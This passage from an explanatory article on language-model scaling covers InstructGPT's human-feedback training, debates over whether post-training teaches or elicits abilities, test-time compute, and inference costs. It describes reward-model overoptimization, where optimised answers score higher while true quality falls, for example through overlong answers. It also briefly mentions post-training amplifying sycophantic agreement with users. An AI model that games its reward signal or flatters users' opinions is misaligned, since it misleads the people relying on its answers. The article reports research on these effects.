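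A one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

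Here *r* is the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, $\pi$ is the probability the model in training gives that answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability the model from the first step gave it. The second term penalizes drifting towards answers that the earlier model would rarely have written. Its average, without the weight $\beta$, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

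This training also lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI reversed most of the decline by mixing some ordinary pretraining text back in, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on two reading tests.

### What the raters compared

Ouyang and colleagues tested models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. They measured how often the contractors preferred each model's answer to one from the same baseline, the 175-billion-parameter model after the first step only. InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters beat this baseline more often than GPT-3 with 175 billion did. This is the basis for the paper's best-known result, that people preferred the tuned model to one more than 100 times its size. The researchers also compared InstructGPT and GPT-3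 directly at 175 billion parameters. The contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given the best prompt that two of the researchers had found after searching for an hour each.

The test favoured InstructGPT in one respect, because the prompts came from people who were already using early versions of it and wrote their requests accordingly. But the results barely changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. They were also similar when the raters were contractors who had produced none of the training data. Agreement among raters was moderate, with two contractors choosing the same answer about 73% of the time. Most comparisons had only one rater, to limit costs.

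Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute. For the largest model, the first step of tuning took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning took 60, together 1.8% of the pretraining figure. These figures exclude the contractors' work, but Ouyang and colleagues say that data collection also cost a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost.

The choice of examples mattered more than their number. OpenAI also tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from the Google collection of Wei, Bosma and colleagues, and the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to that model's 78% of the time. Academic collections consist largely of tasks that a program can grade, such as classifying a text or answering a short question. Such tasks made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

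### Why the loss could not have predicted this

The scaling laws rank the two models in the opposite order. For models with the size and training text of the small and the large GPT-3, the corrected Chinchilla equation gives losses of about 2.3 and 2.0 nats. The large model is better at predicting text, which is all the loss measures. Its reply to the French prompt may even have been a good prediction, since a line that asks for a story about a frog could well come from a list of writing exercises. The contractors, however, judged whether an answer was useful to the person who had asked.

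Measuring the loss on good answers instead of web pages would not reliably fix this. In the first step of Ouyang and colleagues' tuning, the loss on held-out answers by the contractors began to rise after one pass through the examples, the usual sign of overfitting. But the reward model's scores and the human ratings both kept improving with further passes, so OpenAI trained for 16. A plausible reason is that a request can have many good answers. A model can become overconfident about particular wordings, and so predict another person's answer badly, while its own answers get better.

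Model size still mattered after tuning. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a test in which a model has to remove the offensive words from a sentence. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters succeeded 38.5% of the time, and InstructGPT of the same size succeeded 35.6% of the time. The InstructGPT model with about 1.3 billion parameters succeeded only 2.5% of the time, although raters liked its answers to ordinary requests.

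### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

InstructGPT's gains could have come from learning new abilities, or from drawing out abilities GPT-3 already had, which a better prompt or a few more attempts would also have brought out. The difference matters a lot for forecasting. If post-training only draws out existing abilities, pretraining sets the limit on what a finished model can do, and the scaling laws for loss still describe the main source of progress. If post-training teaches new abilities, it is a second source of progress with its own rate of improvement.

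Some of InstructGPT's behaviour looks like elicitation. More than 96% of its tuning data was in English and very little of it concerned code, yet it followed instructions in French and answered questions about programs. When OpenAI asked GPT-3 about the purpose of a list in a short program, it answered the question in about half of its attempts. In another attempt it replied with four multiple-choice options, as if it were continuing an exam paper, and tuning made the answers much more dependable.

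The strong version of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. Pachocki's and Raschka's accounts of post-training are similar.

GPT-4's exam results support the hypothesis. OpenAI ran the multiple-choice parts of its exam collection on the model before and after human feedback, and the average score rose from 73.7% to 74.0%. Scores on individual exams changed more, in both directions. The quantitative section of the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while mathematics on the SAT, a college admission test, fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. Some of this is probably chance, because four changed answers shift the score on a 40-question section by ten points.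 The comparison also leaves out free-response questions, where tuning should matter most, because OpenAI's way of collecting those answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions.

The Google experiments are harder to fit into either account. Wei, Bosma and colleagues tuned a model with 137 billion parameters to produce FLAN. To test whether it had learned to follow instructions in general, they left out whole types of task, trained on the others and tested on the missing type. FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 test sets when neither model was given solved examples. Tuning on the same tasks without written instructions helped much less, so practice on the tasks themselves can't explain the gain. FLAN beat its own base model on only three of seven tests that already took the form of completing a text. Elicitation predicts this result, because the base model needed no instructions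 to attempt these tests.

Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with five models and found that the effect of tuning depended on model size. Tuning clearly helped the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters on unseen types of task, but it made those with 8 billion or fewer worse. They suggest, tentatively, that learning about 40 tasks used up the small models' capacity, while the large ones had capacity left to learn how to follow instructions. On this explanation, tuning does teach a model something, but only if the model is large enough to learn it.

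The threshold did not hold generally. Raters liked the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, which had only 1.3 billion parameters. Figures in *TrainExplorer* (2026) show that models much smaller than FLAN now gain greatly from post-training.

| Test | Qwen3-4B, base | Qwen3-4B, post-trained | SmolLM3-3B, base | SmolLM3-3B, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 21.1% | 82.2% | 6.1% | 83.6% |
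| HumanEval (programming) | 6.1% | 70.1% | 0.6% | 69.5% |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 0.0% | 84.0% | 6.0% | 67.0% |
| Weighted average of seven tests | 4.5% | 44.8% | 4.6% | 46.6% |

Part of these large gains may come from teaching models a format rather than new abilities. *ContractBench* (2026) gives an extreme example. On 33 tasks that require a model to use software tools, all ten base models scored zero, including one with 72 billion parameters. None had learned the format for calling a tool, so each wrote free text and failed before its other abilities could make a difference. Post-training also now covers much more than instruction tuning. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models, uses "instruct" for models that have been through any kind of post-training. A gap between a base model and its "instruct" version can therefore include the effect of reinforcement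 learning on checkable tasks. Whether post-training teaches new abilities is most disputed for this kind of training, which a later section discusses.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training to study how a model comes to agree with a user's stated opinion. The base model already had the mechanism. Post-training amplified the components that carry the user's opinion and left those that retrieve the answer almost unchanged. *Represented but misread* (2026) followed some openly documented models through each stage of post-training and similarly located the change in how a model reads out what it already represents. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) gave base and instruction-tuned models the same further training. The tuned models learned faster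 at first but finished only slightly ahead.

Some evidence counts against the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the shallow part of what alignment training had changed, mostly in the choice of words, and added only that part to a base model. This made the model safe and inoffensive, but it still did worse than the fully trained version on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Critics of the hypothesis also point out that scores on many tasks keep rising through a great deal of post-training, which is odd if the model only needed to learn a format.

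Part of the disagreement comes from the lack of a measurement that separates learning a new ability from revealing an existing one. Accuracy rises with more training examples in both cases, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) observes. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proposes measuring the length of the program that must be added to a model to reach a given level of performance. If a short program is enough, most of the ability was already in the model. By this measure, models reached the same strong performance with far shorter programs after post-training than after pretraining alone. This makes elicitation a matter of degree. An ability that takes a very long program to bring out is present in the base model only in a weak sense, and a user without that program would say the model doesn't have it.

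The limits of tuning are clearer where models learned little in pretraining. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on 94 tasks about how characteristics are distributed in real populations. Every tuned model did at least as well overall as its base version, but both kinds of model did poorly, and tuning lowered the score on a few tasks.

### How much pretraining an improvement is worth

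Even without settling where a gain comes from, one can ask how large it is compared with a gain from scale. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, express it as a compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score after an improvement such as instruction tuning. If an unimproved model of the same family needs compute $C'$ to reach that score, then

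$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised the score as much as five times the pretraining compute would have. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from published results, which often give only a lower bound, and ran no experiments of their own. Most of the methods they examined had a gain above 5 on at least one benchmark, and the one-time training typically took less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining.

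InstructGPT has the highest figure in Davidson and colleagues' summary. Judged by contractors' preferences, the first step of tuning improved the model more than a 30-fold increase in size, and reinforcement learning then improved it more than a further 130-fold increase. All GPT-3 models had trained on the same amount of text, so compute grew in proportion to size, and the two steps together were worth more than a 3,900-fold (30 × 130) increase in training compute. On TruthfulQA and two tests of summarisation, InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters beat GPT-3 with 175 billion, a gain equivalent to more than 130 times the compute. On many other benchmarks there was no gain. Davidson and colleagues consider the preference figure too optimistic, because the reinforcement learning had optimised the model for those preferences.

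The measure divides by the benefit of scale, so it is unreliable when that benefit is small. If extra pretraining hardly helps on a test, even a small improvement from tuning counts as equivalent to a vast amount of pretraining. TruthfulQA is probably an example. Ouyang and colleagues found that their 1.3-billion-parameter model was slightly less truthful than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size. It could still beat the largest GPT-3 because larger GPT-3 models tended to do worse on this test. The gain of 130 would then reflect the failure of scale more than the success of tuning. Where no base model can do the task at any size, as with ContractBench's tool calls, the ratio is undefined.

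The ratio also changes with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats it as a function $f(C)$, where the new method needs compute $C/f(C)$ to match the old method at compute $C$. A single multiplier gives the ratio at only one level of compute. For FLAN on unseen types of task, the ratio would be below 1 at 8 billion parameters and above 1 at 68 billion. A forecaster who measured it only on small models would have dropped a method that later became standard.

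Davidson and colleagues also identify a mismatch between a model's size and its amount of training text as a source of error. This has little effect on the comparison between GPT-3's 1.3-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions. The small one had about 230 training tokens per parameter and the large one 1.7, so one is above Chinchilla's ratio of 20 and the other below it by about the same factor. By the corrected Chinchilla equation, the difference between their losses corresponds to a roughly 130-fold difference in compute, which is also what the ratio of their sizes suggests.

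### A law that rises and then falls

Compute-equivalent gain measures an improvement after the fact and does not predict the next one. For one part of post-training, however, researchers have found an equation that predicts what happens when a model is optimised too hard against a reward model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a neural network in place of human judges because the experiments needed far more judgments than the researchers could afford to buy from people. They treated the scores from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality of an answer. They had this model judge 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the judgments to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of these smaller models and measured how the true quality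 of its answers changed.

They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, as in InstructGPT. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original model by $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With *R* for the change in true quality, the results followed

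$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. The first equation is a parabola. True quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. In the second, the peak lies at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With the invented values $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.2, best-of-*n* sampling gives:

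| Number of answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Change in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | +0.80 |
| 150 | 2.0 | +1.20 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | +1.25 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | +1.20 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | +0.80 |

The small reward model's score rises all the way down such a table, so someone who watched only that score would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-*n* when they had data for up to 1,000 answers, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000. The formula was a real forecast, like OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, and it predicted the result well.

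The initial rise occurs because the small reward model is right more often than not. It also makes random errors, so an answer with a very high score is usually good but also helped by an error in its favour. In the simplest statistical model, if errors and true quality vary equally and independently, half of every gain in score is real, so random errors slow the improvement but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to changes in the language model's answers. As these become unlike any on which the reward model was trained, the rules it learned stop working. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model could learn to score them higher and continue to do so when the answers were already far too long. OpenAI had seen this happen in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup.

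On this reading, $\alpha$ reflects ordinary errors and $\beta$ reflects the failure on unfamiliar answers. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which changed smoothly enough to predict the peak for a given size. A larger language model began with better answers and gained less, but its true quality peaked at almost the same distance. More human judgments also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Gao and colleagues found no equally tidy relation for the amount of data, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still notes.

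The equation also suggests a remedy. A developer can stop at intervals, collect fresh judgments of the model's current answers and train a new reward model. If the total distance *d* is split into *k* equal rounds, and the constants stay the same in each, the second equation gives

$$R = k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

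The last term is the benefit of asking people for feedback again. Gao and colleagues derived it but didn't test it, and it can't hold for very many rounds of feedback because the formula for reinforcement learning fails at short distances.

Later work supports the general shape more firmly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell in the same way. The reinforcement-learning equation fitted this pattern well, but a quadratic in *d* fitted it about as well.

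Unlike the laws for loss, these equations take the starting model as given and relate quality to the distance from it. They don't predict how much more pretraining compute would improve the answers, but they help a developer decide when to stop optimising and how good a reward model to build. Their "true quality" is a score from another network, trained on the choices of OpenAI's contractors. If the contractors preferred answers that only looked correct, the score would include that error, and the curve would not show it.

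## Spending more compute on each answer

Best-of-*n* sampling, which Gao and colleagues used in their reward-model experiments, improves a model's answers without changing any of its parameters. It uses more inference compute, which many papers call test-time compute. Generating ten times as many tokens takes at least ten times the compute, because each token takes more compute as the text before it gets longer.

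Developers spend inference compute in several ways. A model can write a longer chain of thought before it answers. It can also answer the same question many times, and a vote or a checker then chooses one answer. In search, the model proposes several next steps, a second network scores them, and the program continues from the ones with the highest scores.

None of these methods lowers the base model's loss, which measures only how well the model predicts existing text. Suppose a textbook gives a problem followed by its answer, and the model assigns that answer a probability of 0.05. The answer adds −ln 0.05, or 3.0 nats, to the total loss, no matter how many attempts a user would allow. If the model first writes out correct intermediate steps, it might assign the answer a probability of 0.9, because the steps are now part of the text it is continuing. It would then solve the problem far more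 often, but its loss on the textbook page would not change.

### Training and search in a board game

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far inference compute can replace training compute in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself and searches through possible continuations before each move. Jones fixed the search at 64 nodes during training, then tested networks with searches of 1 to 512 nodes.

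A network's strength followed an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of its search compute grew. For players of equal strength on the 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training compute removed the need for about fifteen times as much inference compute. Since $\log_{10} 15 \approx 1.18$, this amounts to

$$C_{\text{inference}} \propto C_{\text{training}}^{-1.18}$$

at a fixed strength, down to a search of a single node. Jones had expected inference compute to be much the cheaper of the two, and offered an explanation for why it could so easily replace training. A search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later fitted Jones's results with a curve made of several joined power laws, which accurately extrapolated the effect of more inference compute.

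Hex suits search unusually well because a program can list every legal move and use the rules to determine who has won. A language model has no such list of possible next thoughts, and it often gets no signal about whether its answer is right.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

Language models can still use extra compute by writing out their working. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got them to do this without further training, using a prompt that gave eight solved problems with the reasoning written out, followed by a new problem. The standard prompt used for comparison gave only the final answers to the examples. The table shows how many of GSM8K's school mathematics problems the models solved.

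| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3 (probably InstructGPT) | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 (probably InstructGPT) | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |

Writing out a chain of thought made most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters perform worse, because their reasoning was fluent but illogical. As with all-or-nothing scoring, every step has to be right, so the chance of success shrinks with each step. In a five-step chain, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time gets all five right 8% of the time, while a model with 90% accuracy per step does so 59% of the time. Better pretraining therefore makes extra inference compute more useful.

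The gain also depended on the number of steps in the problem. Chains of thought lowered the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 90.9% to 88.8% on a set of problems that need a single operation, but raised it from 33.8% to 91.7% on a set that needs several.

Wei and colleagues checked whether the extra tokens alone could explain the improvement. When the largest LaMDA model wrote a row of dots before its answer, it solved 6.4% of the GSM8K problems, about the same as with no reasoning. When it gave its reasoning after the answer, it solved 6.1%. The row of dots was only as long as the equation needed for the problem, so the test did not fully match the compute used in written reasoning. But the second result makes it likely that the model was using the written steps to reach its answer.

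### Many attempts at one problem

A developer can also keep the chain of thought as it is and ask for more of them. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises to 9.6% with ten attempts, 63% with a hundred and over 99.9% with a thousand.

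Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured this on mathematics and programming tests, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. They generated *N* attempts, counted the *C* correct ones and calculated how likely it is that *k* attempts drawn from these *N* include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-C}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

With 2 correct answers among 10 attempts, for example, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The average pass@3 over all problems is the coverage, the share of problems that at least one of three attempts solves.

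On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs in software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model also fixed more bugs than one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same software framework (29.6% compared with 26.7%) and cost less in total ($10.80 compared with $51).

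Coverage often rose almost in a straight line when Brown and colleagues plotted it against the logarithm of the number of attempts. The formula for a single problem doesn't produce such a line, but a mixture of easy and hard problems can. For example, a test could have five equal groups of problems, with success rates per attempt of 0.5, 0.05, 0.005, 0.0005 and 0.00005.

| Attempts per problem | Coverage |
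|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 88% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% |

Up to 10,000 attempts, each tenfold increase adds about 20 percentage points to coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, because the extra attempts are enough to solve the next group of problems. After that, the gains shrink because almost no unsolved problems remain. The slope depends on the mix of problems as well as on the model. If every problem had a success rate of 0.005 per attempt, coverage would rise from 5% at ten attempts to 39% at a hundred and 99% at a thousand.

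Brown and colleagues fitted their curves with

$$\text{coverage} \approx e^{a k^{b}},$$

where *a* and *b* are negative, so that coverage approaches 100% as *k* grows. They took the form from OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's pass rate on programming problems, with attempts in place of training compute. They describe the fits as less exact than the scaling laws for training, and one model's results on formal proofs clearly departed from the curve. Some models gained nothing at all. Every model in the Pythia family, with up to 12 billion parameters, failed every problem in a set of programming contests, even with 10,000 attempts.

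High coverage is useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt. A program's tests or a proof checker can do this, but most questions come with neither. On MATH, a set of competition problems, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When a majority vote or a reward model chose the answer, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote converges on the model's most common answer. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer.

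### When extra inference beats a larger model

A company with a fixed amount of compute can either train a larger model or let a smaller one work longer. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared these choices at equal total compute, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. In some experiments the model repeatedly revised its answers, and in others it searched for solutions using a network that scored each step. Both methods needed special training because the researchers couldn't get good revision or checking from ordinary models by prompting alone.

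Let the smaller model have *N* parameters, $D_{\text{pre}}$ pretraining tokens and $D_{\text{inf}}$ tokens to generate over its lifetime. Its total compute is $6ND_{\text{pre}} + 2ND_{\text{inf}}$. A model with *M* times the parameters, trained on the same text, costs *M* times as much in both stages. If the smaller model spends the whole difference on inference, it can multiply its inference compute by

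$$M + 3\,\frac{D_{\text{pre}}}{D_{\text{inf}}}\,(M - 1).$$

The larger model in the comparison had about 14 times as many parameters. For *M* = 14, the formula gives these allowances at the three levels of use that Snell and colleagues considered.

| Tokens generated per pretraining token | Smaller model's inference compute |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | × 258 |
| 0.79 | × 63 |
| 22 | × 16 |

Compute saved on pretraining can be used to generate answers instead. The same saving provides much more compute per answer for a lightly used model than for a popular product, which has to generate far more answers.

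The researchers sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the smaller model solved them. With light use, the smaller model generally beat the larger one on easy and medium problems. On the hardest problems, or with heavy use, the larger model was usually better. Extra inference compute helped very little on the hardest problems, so it can't replace training compute at one fixed rate across all questions, as it could in Hex.

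In this comparison, the larger model answered only once, with no extra inference compute. It also had no more training text than the smaller one, although Hoffmann and colleagues' results suggest that a better division of training compute between model size and text would have made it stronger. Snell and colleagues also found that choosing the best method for each level of difficulty matched best-of-*n* sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute, such as 64 attempts instead of 256. But they used 2,048 attempts per problem to estimate difficulty and did not count those attempts in the compute budget. A working system would need to estimate difficulty with less compute.

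### OpenAI's two plots for o1

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, made long chains of thought part of a product. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plots o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, against the compute spent on reinforcement learning and, separately, against inference compute. In both plots, accuracy rises along a roughly straight line when compute is on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy is measured on single attempts, so the gain from inference compute did not come from voting among several answers.

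Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that accuracy rose from around 20% to 80% with about 100 times more inference compute, and from around 33% to 66% with about 100 times more reinforcement learning.

OpenAI had removed the numbers from both axes, so nobody outside the company could convert the plots into FLOP, tokens or dollars. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the training axis probably covers only the reasoning stage, because otherwise OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with very incomplete pretraining. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer* says the two axes probably cover very different amounts of compute, because a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model but not on each answer.

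The straight lines look like the ones in papers on scaling laws, but they describe a different relation. In a power law for loss, both axes are logarithmic, and each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the reducible loss. In OpenAI's plots only the compute axis is logarithmic, and each tenfold increase adds the same number of percentage points:

$$\text{accuracy} = a + b \log_{10} C.$$

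This cannot continue, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, whereas the reducible loss can keep shrinking by the same fraction without reaching zero. OpenAI's lines also cover only about two orders of magnitude, while some lines in the 2020 paper cover more than seven. Over this short a range, other curves fit almost as well. The table compares three that pass through 20% and 80%.

| Inference compute | Straight line | S-shaped curve | Power law for the error rate |
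|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 100 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 110% | 94% | 90% |

In the S-shaped curve, the odds of a correct answer quadruple with each tenfold increase in compute. This curve matches the straight line at all three points that OpenAI's range could include, and the two would separate only at the next tenfold increase. The plots are good evidence that more reasoning helped o1 on AIME, but they provide very little information about what happens with more compute than they cover.

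OpenAI's data also don't show that o1 used its compute well. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Toby Ord points out that Brown and colleagues' repeated sampling, which is pure brute force, also gives nearly straight lines between about 20% and 80%. He guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but says the data offer little evidence either way. He wants to see both methods plotted over the same range of compute, where real progress would appear as a steeper slope or a higher plateau.

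### Where more reasoning stops paying

OpenAI also published some results for voting, which show how much the benefit depends on the subject. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Test | o1, one attempt | o1, vote among 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| GPQA, physics | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| GPQA, chemistry | 64.7% | 65.6% |
| GPQA, biology | 69.2% | 68.4% |

With 64 times the compute, o1 gained nine points in mathematics and about one in chemistry, and lost almost one in biology. Differences of a point could be due to chance. The chemistry and biology results were probably weak because many GPQA questions depend on specialist knowledge. A model that has learned something wrongly will tend to repeat the mistake in every attempt, so voting won't correct it. Snell and colleagues chose mathematics for their experiments because they expected inference compute to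 help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs.

With a reliable checker, more attempts kept improving results. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further for programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points with the permitted 50 submissions per problem and 362, enough for a gold medal, with 10,000. The extra submissions helped because the contest's tests identified the programs that worked.

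Some tasks gain nothing from reasoning. OpenAI's evaluators strongly preferred answers from o1-preview, the early version of o1, to GPT-4o's in mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not on some writing and language tasks. Chain-of-thought prompting showed a similar pattern in 2022, lowering the largest GPT-3 model's score on a test of common sense from 79.5% to 73.5%.

A longer chain also takes longer to produce. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results*, o1 needed 70 hours for 400 visual puzzles that GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared chains of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens with majority votes over shorter chains, using a 32-billion-parameter model. The longer chains reached a given accuracy on MATH problems with fewer tokens. But a computer can write many short chains at once, and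 votes reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster. The best way to use inference compute therefore depends on whether a user is short of money or time.

### What long reasoning costs

A company pays for training once and for inference every time someone asks a question. OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, showed how expensive inference can become. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, o3 scored up to 88%, compared with 32% for o1. Its most expensive setting used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as o1's cheapest setting and cost about $3,000 per puzzle. Ord notes that an untrained person would solve one for about $3. The scores don't show how much of the gain came from a better model, because OpenAI had tuned this version of o3 for the test and never ran the two models at the same cost.

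In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that high inference costs will last. He compares the slopes of o1's two plots and finds the one for reinforcement learning about half as steep as the one for inference. A gain that takes 100 times more inference compute would therefore take 10,000 times (100 × 100) more reinforcement learning compute. Companies could afford such increases while they spent little on reinforcement learning, but Ord expects them to become impractical soon. Most further gains would then have to come from more reasoning tokens, which users pay for with each answer.

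Epoch AI agrees that inference compute often seems the more efficient of the two for tasks a model can already solve with enough of it. But it doubts the figure of 10,000 because Ord read the slopes from a few points on axes without numbers. OpenAI's later results for o3 and GPT-5 broadly match his estimate, but better training methods can change the slope. In one study at much smaller scale, an improved method had more than twice the slope of a standard one.

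Epoch's stronger objection is that the price of a fixed result falls quickly. To solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3 rather than 9. Epoch estimates, very roughly, that the price of a fixed result generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At a factor of 10, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen very fast, although it attributes much of the progress in top scores to more expensive models.

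Benchmarks may overstate how much these prices have fallen for ordinary use. Part of the saving comes from small models trained to imitate the reasoning of larger ones. Epoch notes that such models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere.

Even as old results become cheaper to reproduce, each new advance may require more spending than the last. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* raises this possibility about measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need, and a model's time horizon as the length at which it succeeds half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years. If the cost of having AI do an hour's worth of human work has also grown exponentially, AI systems could become able to do long tasks well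 before anyone can afford to use them that way.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why AI costs rise. A developer may spend more on the same task to get a better result, or a model may use more compute because it is doing a larger task. The second kind of increase need not make AI less competitive, because a person's wages also rise with the length of a job. In another analysis, Redwood Research divides the AI's cost by the human cost of the same task. This ratio, measured at each new model's time horizon, has not increased. Among the tasks that models complete, it is no higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones. Even with AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months.

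Ord had found moderate evidence in METR's data that hourly costs were rising. The test with a spending cap addresses the dispute more directly, because it removes the successes that depended on high spending and checks whether the trend remains. But it covers only the kinds of task in METR's collection and assumes that developers can buy the compute at current prices. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* warns that demand from AI agents, which work through very long texts, could soon push up the price of the best models, while everyday users move to smaller and cheaper ones.

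## Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks: a curve with a ceiling

A base model rarely produces thousands of tokens of useful reasoning. Reasoning models learn to do this in a further stage of training, in which a program checks their answers and an algorithm makes successful answers more likely. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning had used a reward model trained on human preferences, but answers get worse when a language model optimises too hard against a reward model. A check against a known solution is harder to exploit, so developers can continue training for much longer.

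### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

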